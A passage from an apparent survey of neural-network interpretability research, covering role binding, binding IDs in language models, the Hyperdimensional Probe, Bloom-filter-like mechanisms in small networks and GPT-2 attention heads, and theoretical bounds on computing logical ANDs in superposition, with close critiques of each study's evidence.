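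The method also found little structure in four networks trained on real sentences. A formula that ignored word order usually approximated their encodings about as well as one that used roles. The networks did show some sensitivity to order on analogies such as "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know", which hold only for certain roles. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training tasks gave these networks little reason to encode sentence structure.

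Their method requires the analyst to guess the roles in advance. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues removed this requirement in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) by learning the roles from the encodings. They applied the method to a network that translated simple commands into sequences of actions. When they edited its encodings according to the learned roles, the output changed as predicted. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) extends the tensor-product hypothesis to language models and uses it to derive several existing interpretability methods.

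### Binding identifiers in language models

Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, it has to track which country goes with which person, which is an example of the binding problem. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that the model attaches an abstract tag, called a binding ID, to each person and country. In this account, Alice and France get one tag, Bob and Thailand get another, and the model answers by finding the country with the same tag as Bob.

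They tested this in LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model from Meta, by editing its activations. If the tags are vectors that the model adds to the activations, the average difference between the activations for the second and first countries should equal the difference between their tags. They estimated this difference from 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries. Accuracy on the original question fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, because the model now placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the tags of the two people had the same effect. Swapping the tags of both the countries and the people restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

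Tags from other tasks also worked for countries, though less accurately. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy and tags from one about fruit gave 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the task's own tags and about 30 percent for random vectors. New tags made by mixing old ones also worked, provided the new tags were far enough apart. However, one question-answering format used a different mechanism, which attached the answer directly to the entity.

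The model attaches these tags by addition, whereas binding in a VSA uses products. Summing everything in the context would bring back the binding problem, since Alice + tag 1 + France + tag 1 doesn't record what each tag was attached to. The scheme works because the model stores "Alice + tag 1" and "France + tag 1" at separate positions in the text. These positions are the slots described above, and the tags show which slots belong together. A VSA decoder that looked for products within a single activation could miss this mechanism.

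Later findings are more complicated. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that Dai and colleagues (2024) found a low-dimensional subspace that encodes the order of the entities, and could rebind an entity by moving its activation within that subspace. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid with one axis for entities and another for relations. Moving an activation across the boundary between two cells changes the attribute the model predicts.

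*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) disputes the view that models retrieve bound items by position alone. Across nine models and ten tasks, position worked well for items near the start or end of a context but was unreliable in the middle. The models also used the identity of the queried item and a direct pointer to the answer. Training can change which mechanism dominates. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model trained only on text relied mainly on position, while models also trained on images matched items by content. So an analyst who finds one binding mechanism in a model should expect others and vary the context length and item order.

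### The Hyperdimensional Probe

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, the researchers chose a VSA code and trained a network to translate the model's activations into it, rather than looking for the model's own binding scheme.

They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random ±1 hypervector of length 4,096. Their texts were 114,099 analogies, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", which covered facts, word forms, family relations and arithmetic. The target code for this example was

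Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso,

with each entry rounded to +1 or −1. The language model read the analogy without its last word. The researchers took the activations at the last token from the second half of the layers, grouped the layers into five clusters, and added the cluster averages to get one vector. An encoder with 55 to 71 million parameters learned to turn this vector into the target code.

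They trained a separate encoder for each of six language models, from GPT-2 medium with 355 million parameters to Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion. On held-out examples, the best encoder's output had a cosine of 0.89 with the target and matched about 94 percent of its signs. A control with shuffled activations scored 0.50 and 75 percent. Rounding can explain why the control scored so high on meaningless input. The sum of two ±1 hypervectors is zero in about half its entries. If rounding turns those zeros into −1, about three quarters of the target's entries are −1, and an encoder that always outputs −1 gets a cosine of about 0.5 and about 75 percent of the signs right. This fits the control's outputs, which were nearly constant and close to −1.

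For the main test, the researchers reworded the analogies in forms such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". They multiplied the encoder's output by concepts from the text, such as "Mexico", and checked whether the hypervector closest to the product was the answer, "peso". The table gives averages over the six models, except for the two controls, which used only Llama 3.1.

| Method | Share of answers found |
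|---|---|
| The model's own next word | 0.35 |
| Logit lens, which converts activations directly into predicted words | 0.54 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 10 strongest latents | 0.46 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 100 strongest latents | 0.82 |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | 0.83 |
| Control: shuffled activations | 0.08 |
| Control: unbinding with unrelated concepts | 0.10 |

The comparison favours the probe, because its encoder was the only one trained on the correct answers. The procedure also used the correct answer to choose which concept to unbind with, although in 80 percent of cases the choice was the obvious one, the word whose partner was missing.

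Llama 4 Scout produced the right next word only 8 percent of the time, while the probe found the answer 87 percent of the time. Much of this gap comes from formatting, since the model's most likely next token was usually a blank space. But in about half the cases, the answer was not among the model's five most likely tokens, and the probe still found both the answer and its partner in 70 percent of those.

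The activations may have contained the answer even though the model failed to output it, or the encoder may have supplied the answer. The reworded analogies reused the pairs from training, so an encoder that detected "Mexico" and a currency question could output the memorised code for Mexico × peso, whether or not the activations contained "peso". The shuffled control rules out an encoder that ignores its input, but not one that detects half of a pair and fills in the rest. *Hyperdimensional Probe* acknowledges the risk of memorisation and reports that the probe returned a concept's partner from the wrong category in about 2 percent of cases.

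The analyst could test for memorisation by training the encoder on false pairs, with each country assigned a random currency. If the probe then found the false currencies as often as it had found the true ones, its success with the true ones would be weak evidence about the model.

The same uncertainty applies to the probe's failures. It returned no concept for 35 percent of analogies about categories, such as limousines and cars, and for roughly 90 percent of those about arithmetic. *Hyperdimensional Probe* suggests that these tasks require more abstract reasoning. They were also the two smallest groups in the corpus, at 5 and 6 percent of the examples, so the encoder may simply have been trained on too few of them.

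Even if the activations contain both concepts, the experiment doesn't show that the model binds them by multiplication. The researchers chose that operation and trained the encoder to produce it. If they had instead given each pair its own random hypervector, an encoder might have learned that code equally well. The task also didn't pose the binding problem, because the model had learned Mexico's currency in training, so "Mexico" and "currency" are enough to determine "peso". In the story about Alice and Bob, either person could live in either country, and the model can only get the right pairing from the text. A stronger test of the probe would use such arbitrary pairs and keep some combinations of familiar concepts out of the encoder's training.

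A second experiment in *Hyperdimensional Probe* used questions about Wikipedia articles, with codes that bundled the important words without binding them into pairs. For Llama 3.1, the cosine similarity between the encoder's output and the target was 0.53, compared with 0.24 for shuffled activations. The concepts that the probe found were less similar to the question after the model had written its answer than before. Similarity fell by 4.8 percent overall and by 8.0 percent when the answer was wrong, which the researchers interpreted as the model losing focus on the question. But the correlation between answer quality and the share of question concepts found after the answer was only 0.2.

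The researchers say that translating in only one direction rules out causal tests. As a first step beyond this, they trained a version with a decoder that turns concepts back into activations. They used it to change the language of a model's output by removing the vector for the current language and adding the vector for another. Across 56 language pairs, this worked 64 percent of the time on average, ranging from 20 to 96 percent. In one example, a French phrase about a place in Utah led to a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol, so the edit may have changed more than the language.

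This shows that vectors from the decoder can affect what the model does. But each edit involved a single concept, and adding a language vector requires no binding. Testing binding would require replacing Mexico × peso with Mexico × krone in the code, converting the result back into activations, and checking that the model changed only its answer about Mexico.

### Attention as binding

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes that transformers already contain a VSA in their attention mechanism. At each position in a text, attention computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each available position. The better the match, the more of that position's value vector goes into the output. On Dhayalkar's reading, the keys are roles, the values are fillers, and a query unbinds the filler whose role it matches. The activations then bundle the results from many layers.

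Part of this analogy is exact. If attention weighted each value by the plain inner product of the query q with the key kⱼ, its output would be

Σⱼ ⟨q, kⱼ⟩vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ)q,

which is how we read a filler out of a sum of tensor products. Standard attention also applies a softmax, which makes the weights positive, gives the best matches a larger share and scales the total to 1. This works somewhat like a clean-up step. Unlike a VSA, though, standard attention never adds the key-value pairs together into one vector. It keeps them at separate positions, as with binding IDs, so values interfere only when a query matches several keys.

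The equation holds for any keys and values, including those of an untrained network, so it can't show that a trained model uses keys as roles. Similarly, the Hyperdimensional Probe can't show that a model multiplies concepts. *Attention as Binding* reports no experiments. Dhayalkar also lists reasons the analogy may fail in practice: learned keys overlap, one attention head may do several jobs, and attention is often spread over many positions.

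*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) studied texts that place items in boxes and end with a question about where one item is. It found separate subspaces of the queries and keys for the order of the items and for their identity, and tested both by intervening on them. Order fits the idea of a role better than identity does, because when the model uses identity, it finds the box by matching the item itself, which would normally count as a filler.

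Dhayalkar proposes three measurements that would test the analogy more directly: how well a probe recovers a filler given its role, how quickly recovery fails as the number of bound pairs grows, and how closely a known binding operation reproduces what an attention head does. The third could distinguish multiplication from added tags, but Dhayalkar does not apply any of the three measurements to a trained model.

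## Looking for a Bloom filter inside a network

Sometimes a network needs only a yes or no for each item on a long list, such as whether a token could come next in a text or has already appeared in it. A Bloom filter stores the set of items marked yes in a fixed number of bits. The theory of Bloom filters predicts how often a filter makes mistakes and on which items, so a claim that a network contains one is easier to test than most comparisons with coding theory. In 2026, researchers reported one candidate in a small network trained on an artificial task and several more in the attention heads of GPT-2.

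### How large a filter has to be

Suppose a filter has d bits and k stored items, and r hash functions give each item r positions. Storing the items means choosing a random position rk times. Each choice misses a given position with probability 1 − 1/d, so that position still holds a 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/d)^(rk), which is close to e^(−rk/d). An absent item causes a false positive if all r of its positions hold a 1, so

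false positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−rk/d))^r.

More hash functions give an absent item more chances to hit a 0, but they also fill the array with ones. Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, show that the best compromise is r = (d/k) ln 2, which leaves about half the array at 0. The rate is then (1/2)^r, and keeping it at p takes

d = k log₂(1/p) / ln 2

bits.

Suppose an activation has to mark 20 possible next tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size of GPT-2's. If we allow an average of 0.01 false positives per input, each of the other 49,980 tokens can have a false-positive rate of at most 0.0000002. The formula gives about 640 bits, with 22 positions per token. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so the filter would fit even at one bit per dimension. Using all 768 bits, with 27 positions per token, would reduce false positives to about one per 2,000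 inputs.

The set can be stored more compactly. A plain list of 20 token numbers needs 320 bits, at 16 bits each, and counting the possible sets gives a minimum of 251. Broder and Mitzenmacher calculate that a Bloom filter needs only 1.44 times the minimum, but their approximation assumes that the filter may have many more false positives than stored items. The filter's advantage for a network is that it is easy to read, because one inner product counts how many of a token's positions hold a 1.

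The filter is also more accurate than random directions of the same width. By the normal approximation used earlier, a linear readout of random directions with a threshold at 1/2 would give about 49 false positives per input at width 768, and no other threshold would bring total errors below about one per input. The Bloom filter does better because a position holds a 1 no matter how many stored tokens share it. Every stored token therefore has a count of exactly 27, so the threshold can be 27. If the positions held sums, the counts for stored tokens would vary, and a linear readout would do no better than with random directions.

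So a Bloom filter is feasible at GPT-2's width, but that isn't evidence that GPT-2 contains one. GPT-2's 768 numbers also have to represent how likely each token is, and other codes would fit in the same space.

### A network that learned a filter

Gibson (2026) trained a small network on a version of this problem in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Each input was a random set of k tokens from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network received the sum of the tokens' embeddings, each multiplied by a random positive weight. It had to output a probability of 1/k for each token in the set and zero for every other token. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output.

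Gibson also designed weights by hand that make such a network implement a Bloom filter exactly:

1. Each token gets a random set of positions, its hash. Its embedding is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere.
2. The weighted sum of the embeddings is positive at every position in the union of the hashes and 0 everywhere else.
3. The hidden layer clamps the positive values to a constant c. A neuron with a negative bias computes ReLU(x − c), the amount by which the value x exceeds c, and subtracting this from x leaves c. This works as long as no token's weight is below c.
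4. The output score for each token is the inner product of the clamped values with the token's hash. It reaches its maximum only if the union covers the whole hash. With a large enough scale factor, the tokens at the maximum share nearly all the probability equally.

The clamp gives tokens with small weights the same score as tokens with large weights. A threshold on a linear readout could miss the tokens with small weights.

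The trained network's weights resembled this design. The weights from the tokens to the hidden neurons fell into two separate clusters, so each token's large positive weights could serve as its hash. The weights from the neurons to the output scores also formed two clusters. A neuron had a large negative weight to a token's score exactly when it had a large positive weight from that token. These output weights are negative because the neurons subtract from the scores, as in step 3.

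Gibson then multiplied the activations by the hidden layer's input weights to view them position by position. The values inside the union of hashes varied widely before the hidden layer, in clusters that seemed to correspond to the number of hashes sharing a position, but lay in a fairly narrow range after it. On every input Gibson tried, positions outside the union had clearly lower values. An analyst who looked only at the raw activations could have missed this pattern, because nothing in training pushed the hash positions to line up with individual entries of the activation.

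The network's mistakes are even better evidence, because a Bloom filter should wrongly accept a token only if the union of the correct tokens' hashes completely covers that token's hash. On most random sets, the network gave nearly all the probability to the correct tokens, but on a small and clearly separate group of sets, it gave them noticeably less. In the example that Gibson examined, one wrong token received about the same probability as each correct one, and its hash was completely covered. Tokens whose hashes had one uncovered position received much smaller probabilities, all similar to one another. In a larger sample, no token with an incompletely covered hash received a high probability.

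In the 640-bit filter above, a token misses by one position on roughly a quarter of inputs, about 22 times as often as a full false positive occurs. The network therefore needs a large gap between the scores for a complete match and a match with one position missing, and Gibson found such a gap.

Gibson also noticed that false positives tend to occur when the active tokens' hashes overlap unusually little. Less overlap means a larger union, which covers more of the other tokens' hashes. If the 20 hashes in the 640-bit filter had no positions in common, they would fill 440 positions rather than the usual 320 or so, and about 13 wrong tokens would match. Features that are active together should normally have directions that overlap as little as possible, but in a Bloom filter it helps if their hashes share positions. This can't apply to all tokens, because tokens with similar hashes are hard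 to tell apart.

The Bloom filter account does not yet fully explain the network. Gibson estimated each correct token's score from its hash and the weights, but the estimates varied too much to explain why the network divided the probability so evenly. The trained network's large weights also vary in size, whereas the hand-designed ones are all equal. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) describe a network that learned a similar binary code when trained on the fourth power of its error. They list nearly the same gaps in their explanation. They add that both trained networks outperform the hand-designed alternatives, so training must have found some improvement that the simple descriptions omit.

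Gibson argues that this kind of code needs far less width than ordinary superposition for a small average error. Its width grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the false positive rate, while methods that keep every reading within a small error need a width that grows as a power of the required accuracy. The comparison is fair when the task is only to detect which tokens are present, but random directions with a threshold also need only logarithmic growth for that task, so the Bloom filter improves on them by a constant factor.

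### Attention heads that detect repeated words

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) looked for Bloom filters in trained language models. An attention head could test whether the current token has appeared before by comparing that token's query with the keys of earlier tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. L1H11 means head 11 in layer 1, with both heads and layers numbered from 0.

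Balogh wrote 100 sets of three sentences. One sentence in each set repeated a content word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Another repeated no content words, and the third replaced the second occurrence with a synonym such as "physician". Balogh defined a head's selectivity as the average attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence, divided by the average attention from a new word to a random earlier position.

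Four heads had selectivities between 51 and 146, while the next highest selectivity was 2.7. Three of the four never missed a repeat, and the fourth, L3H0, missed one in 238. A network with the same architecture and random weights had no such heads, so training produced them. The four heads were also selective for repeats in ordinary Wikipedia text, with selectivities between 15 and 54.

These results show that the heads respond to repetition, which researchers partly knew already. L0H5, L0H1 and L1H11 rank first, second and fourth among GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads, a type that earlier work had identified while studying how the model handles repeated names. Balogh's new claim was about capacity. As a Bloom filter fills, its false positive rate should rise along the formula's curve.

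In the original experiment, Balogh stored more tokens by making the text longer. The formula fitted L3H0 with an R² of 0.99, and the fitted values were 59 bits and 2.16 hash functions. But longer texts also change how attention is spread, so Balogh repeated the test with every text 200 tokens long. Each text contained a varying number of different tokens to remember, five new tokens as probes, and padding. A probe counted as a false positive if it gave more than 0.1 of its attention to the remembered tokens. The table gives the false positive rates in percent. The last column is calculated from the formula, using the best whole number of hash functions for each row.

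| Tokens to remember | L1H11 | L0H1 | L0H5 | L3H0 | 64-bit Bloom filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 97.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 100 | 22 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 100 | 54 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 100 | 79 |
| 180 | 100 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 100 | 94 |

L3H0 gave a false positive on every probe, even with only five tokens to remember, and so did the ordinary heads that Balogh used as controls. Balogh therefore reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends broadly to earlier text. The changing length of the texts had produced its original curve. An excellent fit with believable parameters was not enough to identify a Bloom filter, even though the fitted size of 59 bits had looked especially believable for a head whose keys have 64 entries.

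### Does L1H11 match the formula?

Balogh calls L1H11 a classic Bloom filter, because the formula fits its five points with an R² of 1.0. But three of those points are at 100 percent, where any curve that levels off at 100 would fit. The other two points have to determine two free parameters, the number of bits and the number of hash functions, so a near-perfect fit was almost guaranteed. For example, the curve

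1 / (1 + (3.95/n)^2.21),

where n is the number of tokens to remember, also gives 62.7 percent at n = 5 and 97.3 percent at n = 20, and it reaches 99.6 percent at n = 50. It is an ordinary S-shaped curve that has nothing to do with hashing. Balogh acknowledges that five points give little power to compare models. Measurements at every load from 1 to 20 would be a much better test.

The fitted values are about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions. A real filter can't have 0.86 hash functions, but this isn't a serious problem, because one hash function and 5 bits would give 63 and 98 percent. However, a Bloom filter with one hash function is just ordinary hashing, as Broder and Mitzenmacher note. The head would sort tokens into five boxes and report a repeat whenever a token's box was already occupied.

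A 5-bit filter would be useless in most texts, because once all its bits are set, it reports every token as a repeat. But L1H11 could still pick out repeats in Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens, most of which presumably contained far more than 20 different tokens, enough to fill such a filter. It gave about 23 times as much attention to earlier occurrences of a repeated token as it gave in comparisons without a repeat.

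The test might also produce a curve like this without a filter. Increasing the number of tokens to remember left less padding, so tokens that counted towards a false positive made up more of the text. In a separate analysis of how the heads' errors combine, Balogh added up the attention to all the earlier tokens before comparing it with 0.1. If the capacity test did the same, a head that spread its attention evenly over 200 positions would put 2.5 percent of it on 5 tokens, 10 percent on 20 and 25 percent on 50. Its false positive rate would jump from 0 to 100 percent without any memory filling up. L1H11 may not spread its attention evenly, but the experiment would have to keep the number of counted positions fixed to rule out this explanation.

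L0H1 and L0H5 are much more accurate than the formula predicts for a 64-bit filter. At 180 tokens, such a filter would give false positives on 94 percent of probes, while these heads gave 4.0 and 0.7 percent. Balogh describes them as high-capacity filters whose mechanism is still unknown. However, there is no reason to expect a 64-bit limit, because a key has 64 real numbers rather than 64 bits, and attention keeps a separate key for every token. With 180 tokens, the head has access to 180 keys, or 11,520 numbers. A Bloom filter's error rate rises as items are added because they all share one fixed array, whereas attention stores another key for each added token.

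The heads' mistakes are also consistent with the heads comparing words directly with separate keys. Balogh replaced repeated words with others at ten levels of similarity, measured by the cosine between the words' embeddings. L0H5 gave false positives 37 percent of the time at a cosine of 0.9 and none at 0.5. L1H11 gave them 85 percent of the time at 0.9. A standard Bloom filter uses random hash positions, so a word similar to a stored one is no more likely to cause a false positive than any other word.

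Balogh suggests that the heads instead implement a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, a variant in which similar items get similar hashes. That would explain the effect of similarity, but so would ordinary attention, since similar words tend to have similar keys. The results don't favour the filter, which is the more complicated explanation. It would still have a fixed array, so its errors should increase as the array fills, but the two most accurate heads show little sign of this.

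### Telling an implementation from a resemblance

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, even in small models. In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained simple transformers to count how often each item occurred in a sequence. They found two qualitatively different methods, which they call relation-based and inventory-based counting. Details such as the attention mechanism and activation function affected which method a model could implement. So knowing that an attention head detects repeated items isn't enough to tell how it keeps track of them.

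The evidence from weights and errors is much stronger for Gibson's network than for the GPT-2 heads. Gibson could read each token's hash from the weights and use it to explain which wrong tokens the network would accept. Balogh measured attention patterns but did not analyse the query and key weights, and so had no hashes to check. The capacity formula predicts only how many errors a filter makes, and many other mechanisms could produce the same number of errors. A prediction of which specific tokens should cause errors together would be much harder to match by accident.

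Changing the activations would test the explanation further. In their network, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the values produced by one feature onto the neurons that carried another. The output switched to the second feature in every case, which showed that the choice of neurons identified the feature. Gibson reports no such experiment. If the explanation is right, raising the activation at the only uncovered position in a token's hash should make the network accept that token. Clearing a position should make it reject every accepted token whose hash includes that position, without affecting the others.

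Balogh did replace the outputs of the four original candidate heads in GPT-2 with their averages. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 9.3 percent on sentences with repeated words and 13.0 percent on sentences without them. The heads evidently help the model predict text, but this result doesn't tie their contribution to repetition. Setting their outputs to zero instead raised perplexity by 14.3 percent on sentences with repeated words and hardly changed it on the others. Balogh puts less weight on that result because zero is an unnatural output for a head, and the same procedure gave wildly different results across control heads.

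A more specific intervention could move a head's internal state into a different context. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, by Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, studied heads that select the items in a list that meet a criterion, such as being a fruit. These heads are not Bloom filters, despite their name. They encode the criterion in their queries, and moving such a query into a different context made the model apply the same criterion there. This result shows what the query does, which can't be determined from an average drop in performance.

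For the repetition heads, the most informative change would be to hide one remembered token at a time. A false positive in a Bloom filter usually occurs because several stored items together set all of the new item's positions to 1. Hiding one of those items should remove the error if it alone sets any of these positions, but positions that another item also sets should stay at 1. With separate keys, a false positive should usually come from one similar token, and hiding any other token should do little more than slightly rescale the attention weights.

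The last layer may be a better place to look for a Bloom filter in a language model, since a single activation of fixed width there determines the probabilities of every possible next token. Gibson had this problem in mind, but states that there is no evidence that language models solve it with Bloom filters. An earlier proof that Gibson cites shows that one activation can also give a small set of tokens the highest scores by using random output weights and no hashes. Gibson doubts, however, that a trained network could compute the required activation. An analyst could first check whether the weights from the last layer's neurons to the output tokens fall into two clusters. If they do, the resulting hashes should predict which unsuitable tokens receive high probabilities when particular sets of tokens are likely.

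## Estimating what it costs to compute on superposed features

The decoders and filters discussed so far recover values that a layer already stores. A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones. For example, it might combine "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog" into a feature that is active only when both are. The network computes in superposition if it computes more such features than the layer has neurons.

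Random directions work well for storing features, so the weights don't need to record anything specific about each one. But a computed feature must also have the right value on every input, so the weights have to record which stored features it depends on. Combining features usually needs a nonlinear step too. For example, the best linear estimate of the AND of two on-off features is half their sum minus 1/4, which is wrong by 1/4 on every input. Applying a threshold would fix this, but that is a nonlinear step that neurons have to perform.

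### Computing every AND at once

*Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) proposes a test problem called universal AND. The input is a list of m on-off features with at most k active, and one layer of neurons has to compute the AND of every pair. The layer succeeds if, for each pair, some fixed linear readout of the neurons gives the AND's value to within ε on every allowed input.

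The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair of features. The neuron for features a and b computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. A thousand features would need 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, share neurons between pairs instead:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each connection has weight 1 and exists with probability p.
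2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs 0 if at most one of its features is active, and otherwise one less than the number active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

A layer with 14 neurons can do this for eight features, which form 28 pairs. The neurons connect to these sets of features:

1234, 5678, 1256, 3478, 1357, 2468, 1278, 3456, 1368, 2457, 1458, 2367, 1467, 2358.

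In this example the sets are chosen by design, so that every pair of features shares exactly three neurons and every three features share exactly one. If features 1 and 2 are active, neurons 1234, 1256 and 1278 output 1 and the rest output 0. The readout for "1 AND 2" averages those three neurons and gives 1. The readout for "1 AND 5" averages neurons 1256, 1357 and 1458 and gives 1/3, because feature 2 also connects to one of them. With more active features, the readings rise:

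| Active features | 1 AND 2 | 1 AND 5 | 5 AND 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

A threshold at 5/6 gives the right answer for all 28 pairs when at most three features are active. With four active, "1 AND 5" can give a reading of 1 even though feature 5 is inactive. "1 AND 2" correctly gives the same reading in the first row, so no fixed threshold works for both.

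The random construction has the same kind of error. A shared neuron's output is too high only if the neuron also connects to other active features. If one feature of the pair is active, the average error is (k − 1)p. If neither is active, a shared neuron produces output only when it connects to at least two other active features, so the average error is about k²p²/2. A small p keeps the error low, but each pair shares about p²d of the d neurons, and the readout needs enough shared neurons to average out chance overlaps. Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d and prove that, for a fixed k, on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough.

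This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the growth rate alone doesn't determine how many neurons a layer of realistic size needs. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Dividing by ε² for an error of 0.1 raises it to 2.5 × 10¹², more than the 5 × 10¹¹ neurons that the obvious solution needs. The formula for p also fails in small layers. A reader of the original post pointed out that with 100 features and 100 neurons, it gives a probability of 2.12.

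The construction needs far fewer neurons than this bound suggests. Suppose a million features each have their own input and at most two are active. If each connection exists with probability 0.24, about 5,500 neurons give a 99 percent chance that a threshold at 1/2 computes all 500 billion ANDs correctly on every allowed input. This figure comes from applying a standard bound on random sums to every possible mistake. The number of neurons needed rises steeply with k, the maximum number of active features. For k = 20, the same calculation gives about 16 million neurons, with a connection probability of about 0.012.

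### Inputs that are already in superposition

Inside a network, the inputs to a layer are usually in superposition too, so the neurons cannot connect to features directly. Hänni and colleagues first read each feature with a linear readout and then apply the random connections. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can perform both.

Each neuron now adds up about pm noisy readings, mostly of inactive features. If each reading has an error of about √(k/d) and the errors have random signs, they add up to about √(pmk/d). For pairs to share any neurons, p must be at least about 1/√d. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of k, the total error therefore stays small only if d is larger than about m^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million features. The paper's abstract gives this width, though one of its theorems gives a smaller width, √m.

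### Why deep networks need correction layers

Errors that are harmless after one layer can make later layers wrong. Suppose two active features each read as 0.8 instead of 1. A neuron that computes their AND outputs 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Combining two results of 0.6 in the same way gives 0.2, and combining two results of 0.2 gives a negative sum, which the neuron outputs as 0. The error doubles at each layer until the output reaches 0, so after three layers the network computes "false" for a statement that is true.

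Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It turns a noisy encoding of the features into a cleaner one:

1. Read every feature with a linear readout.
2. Assign each feature a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each, and add the feature's reading to those neurons.
3. Round the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

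A few ReLUs can do the rounding. For example, 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3, so it turns 0.8 back into 1. Adding shifted copies produces a staircase with more steps. The correction fails if noise moves a neuron's total by more than 1/3. It also fails if too many active features share a neuron and push its total outside the range the staircase covers, but sparsity makes this rare.

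A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can carry out a logical circuit with m features at each step, using twice as many layers as the circuit has steps. The required width is of order m^(2/3)k², again ignoring logarithms. For a million features, that is 10,000k², so the network has fewer neurons than features only if k is below 10. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the paper gives only a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

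The theory shows that this kind of deep computation needs some way to stop errors from growing, but it doesn't show that trained networks do this by rounding. Rounding would also destroy any feature whose exact strength matters. If a network rounds its activations, small changes to them should have little effect on later layers. Researchers have tested this prediction in language models.

How accurately a layer represents its features matters for the same reason. Take two numbers between −1 and 1, and let each feature be active when its number is positive. A linear probe can classify both features perfectly. But no layer with finite weights can output their AND to within a small error on every input, because the output would have to jump from about 0 to about 1 between almost identical inputs. One layer of ReLUs can still make the AND linearly separable, because it can compute the smaller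 of the two numbers, which is positive exactly when both features are active. Hänni and colleagues incorrectly state that no layer could do this.

### Counting the bits needed to choose the functions

Universal AND has a fixed list of outputs. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied an architecture that must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, given suitable weights. They used a counting argument to prove a lower bound on its size.

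Suppose a network must compute three ANDs: "1 AND 2", "1 AND 3" and "2 AND 3". We can assign them to the three outputs in six different orders. Each order needs different weights, because networks with the same weights behave identically. The weights therefore need at least six possible settings, which takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. In general, m′ functions have m′! possible orders, so the weights need at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows as m′ log m′.

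For a million functions, this comes to about 18.5 million bits. A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can hold on the order of d² bits, so d² must be at least of order m′ log m′, and the width d at least of order √(m′ log m′). Ignoring constants, that is about 4,500 neurons for a million functions. With the constants included, two layers of 16-bit weights would have enough bits at a width of 760.

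Storing the results takes a width of order log m′, or about 20 dimensions if we again drop the constants. The real number is higher here too, since Vompa's formula gives about 300 dimensions for reading all million values to within 1/2 on a typical input with two active features. So storage capacity grows exponentially with width, while the number of freely chosen functions a layer can compute grows only as d²/log d.

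Adler and Shavit use an error-correcting code to extend the argument to networks that make mistakes. They test the network on m′ inputs, each of which activates the two features of one AND. They select a large set of orders, any two of which give different outputs on a substantial fraction of the tests. Each order's outputs form a codeword, with one symbol per test. A network with some wrong outputs produces a damaged codeword, but the nearest codeword is still the one for the intended order. The weights must therefore still hold enough information to identify the order, and the bound still scales as m′ log m′ for any fixed error rate below one half.

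The choice of test inputs matters because most inputs with two active features activate none of the chosen ANDs when m′ is much smaller than the number of pairs. A network that always output zero would be right on nearly all inputs with two active features without using any parameters.

### A network that nearly reaches the bound

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that needs only slightly more neurons than their bound. It gives each output its own small random set of neurons, called an output channel. In the simplest case, where each input feature belongs to only one AND, the network works as follows:

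1. Recover the input features approximately with linear readouts.
2. Send both features of each AND to the neurons in its channel and subtract 1, so that a ReLU leaves 1 only if both are active.
3. Average the neurons in each channel to get the value of its AND.
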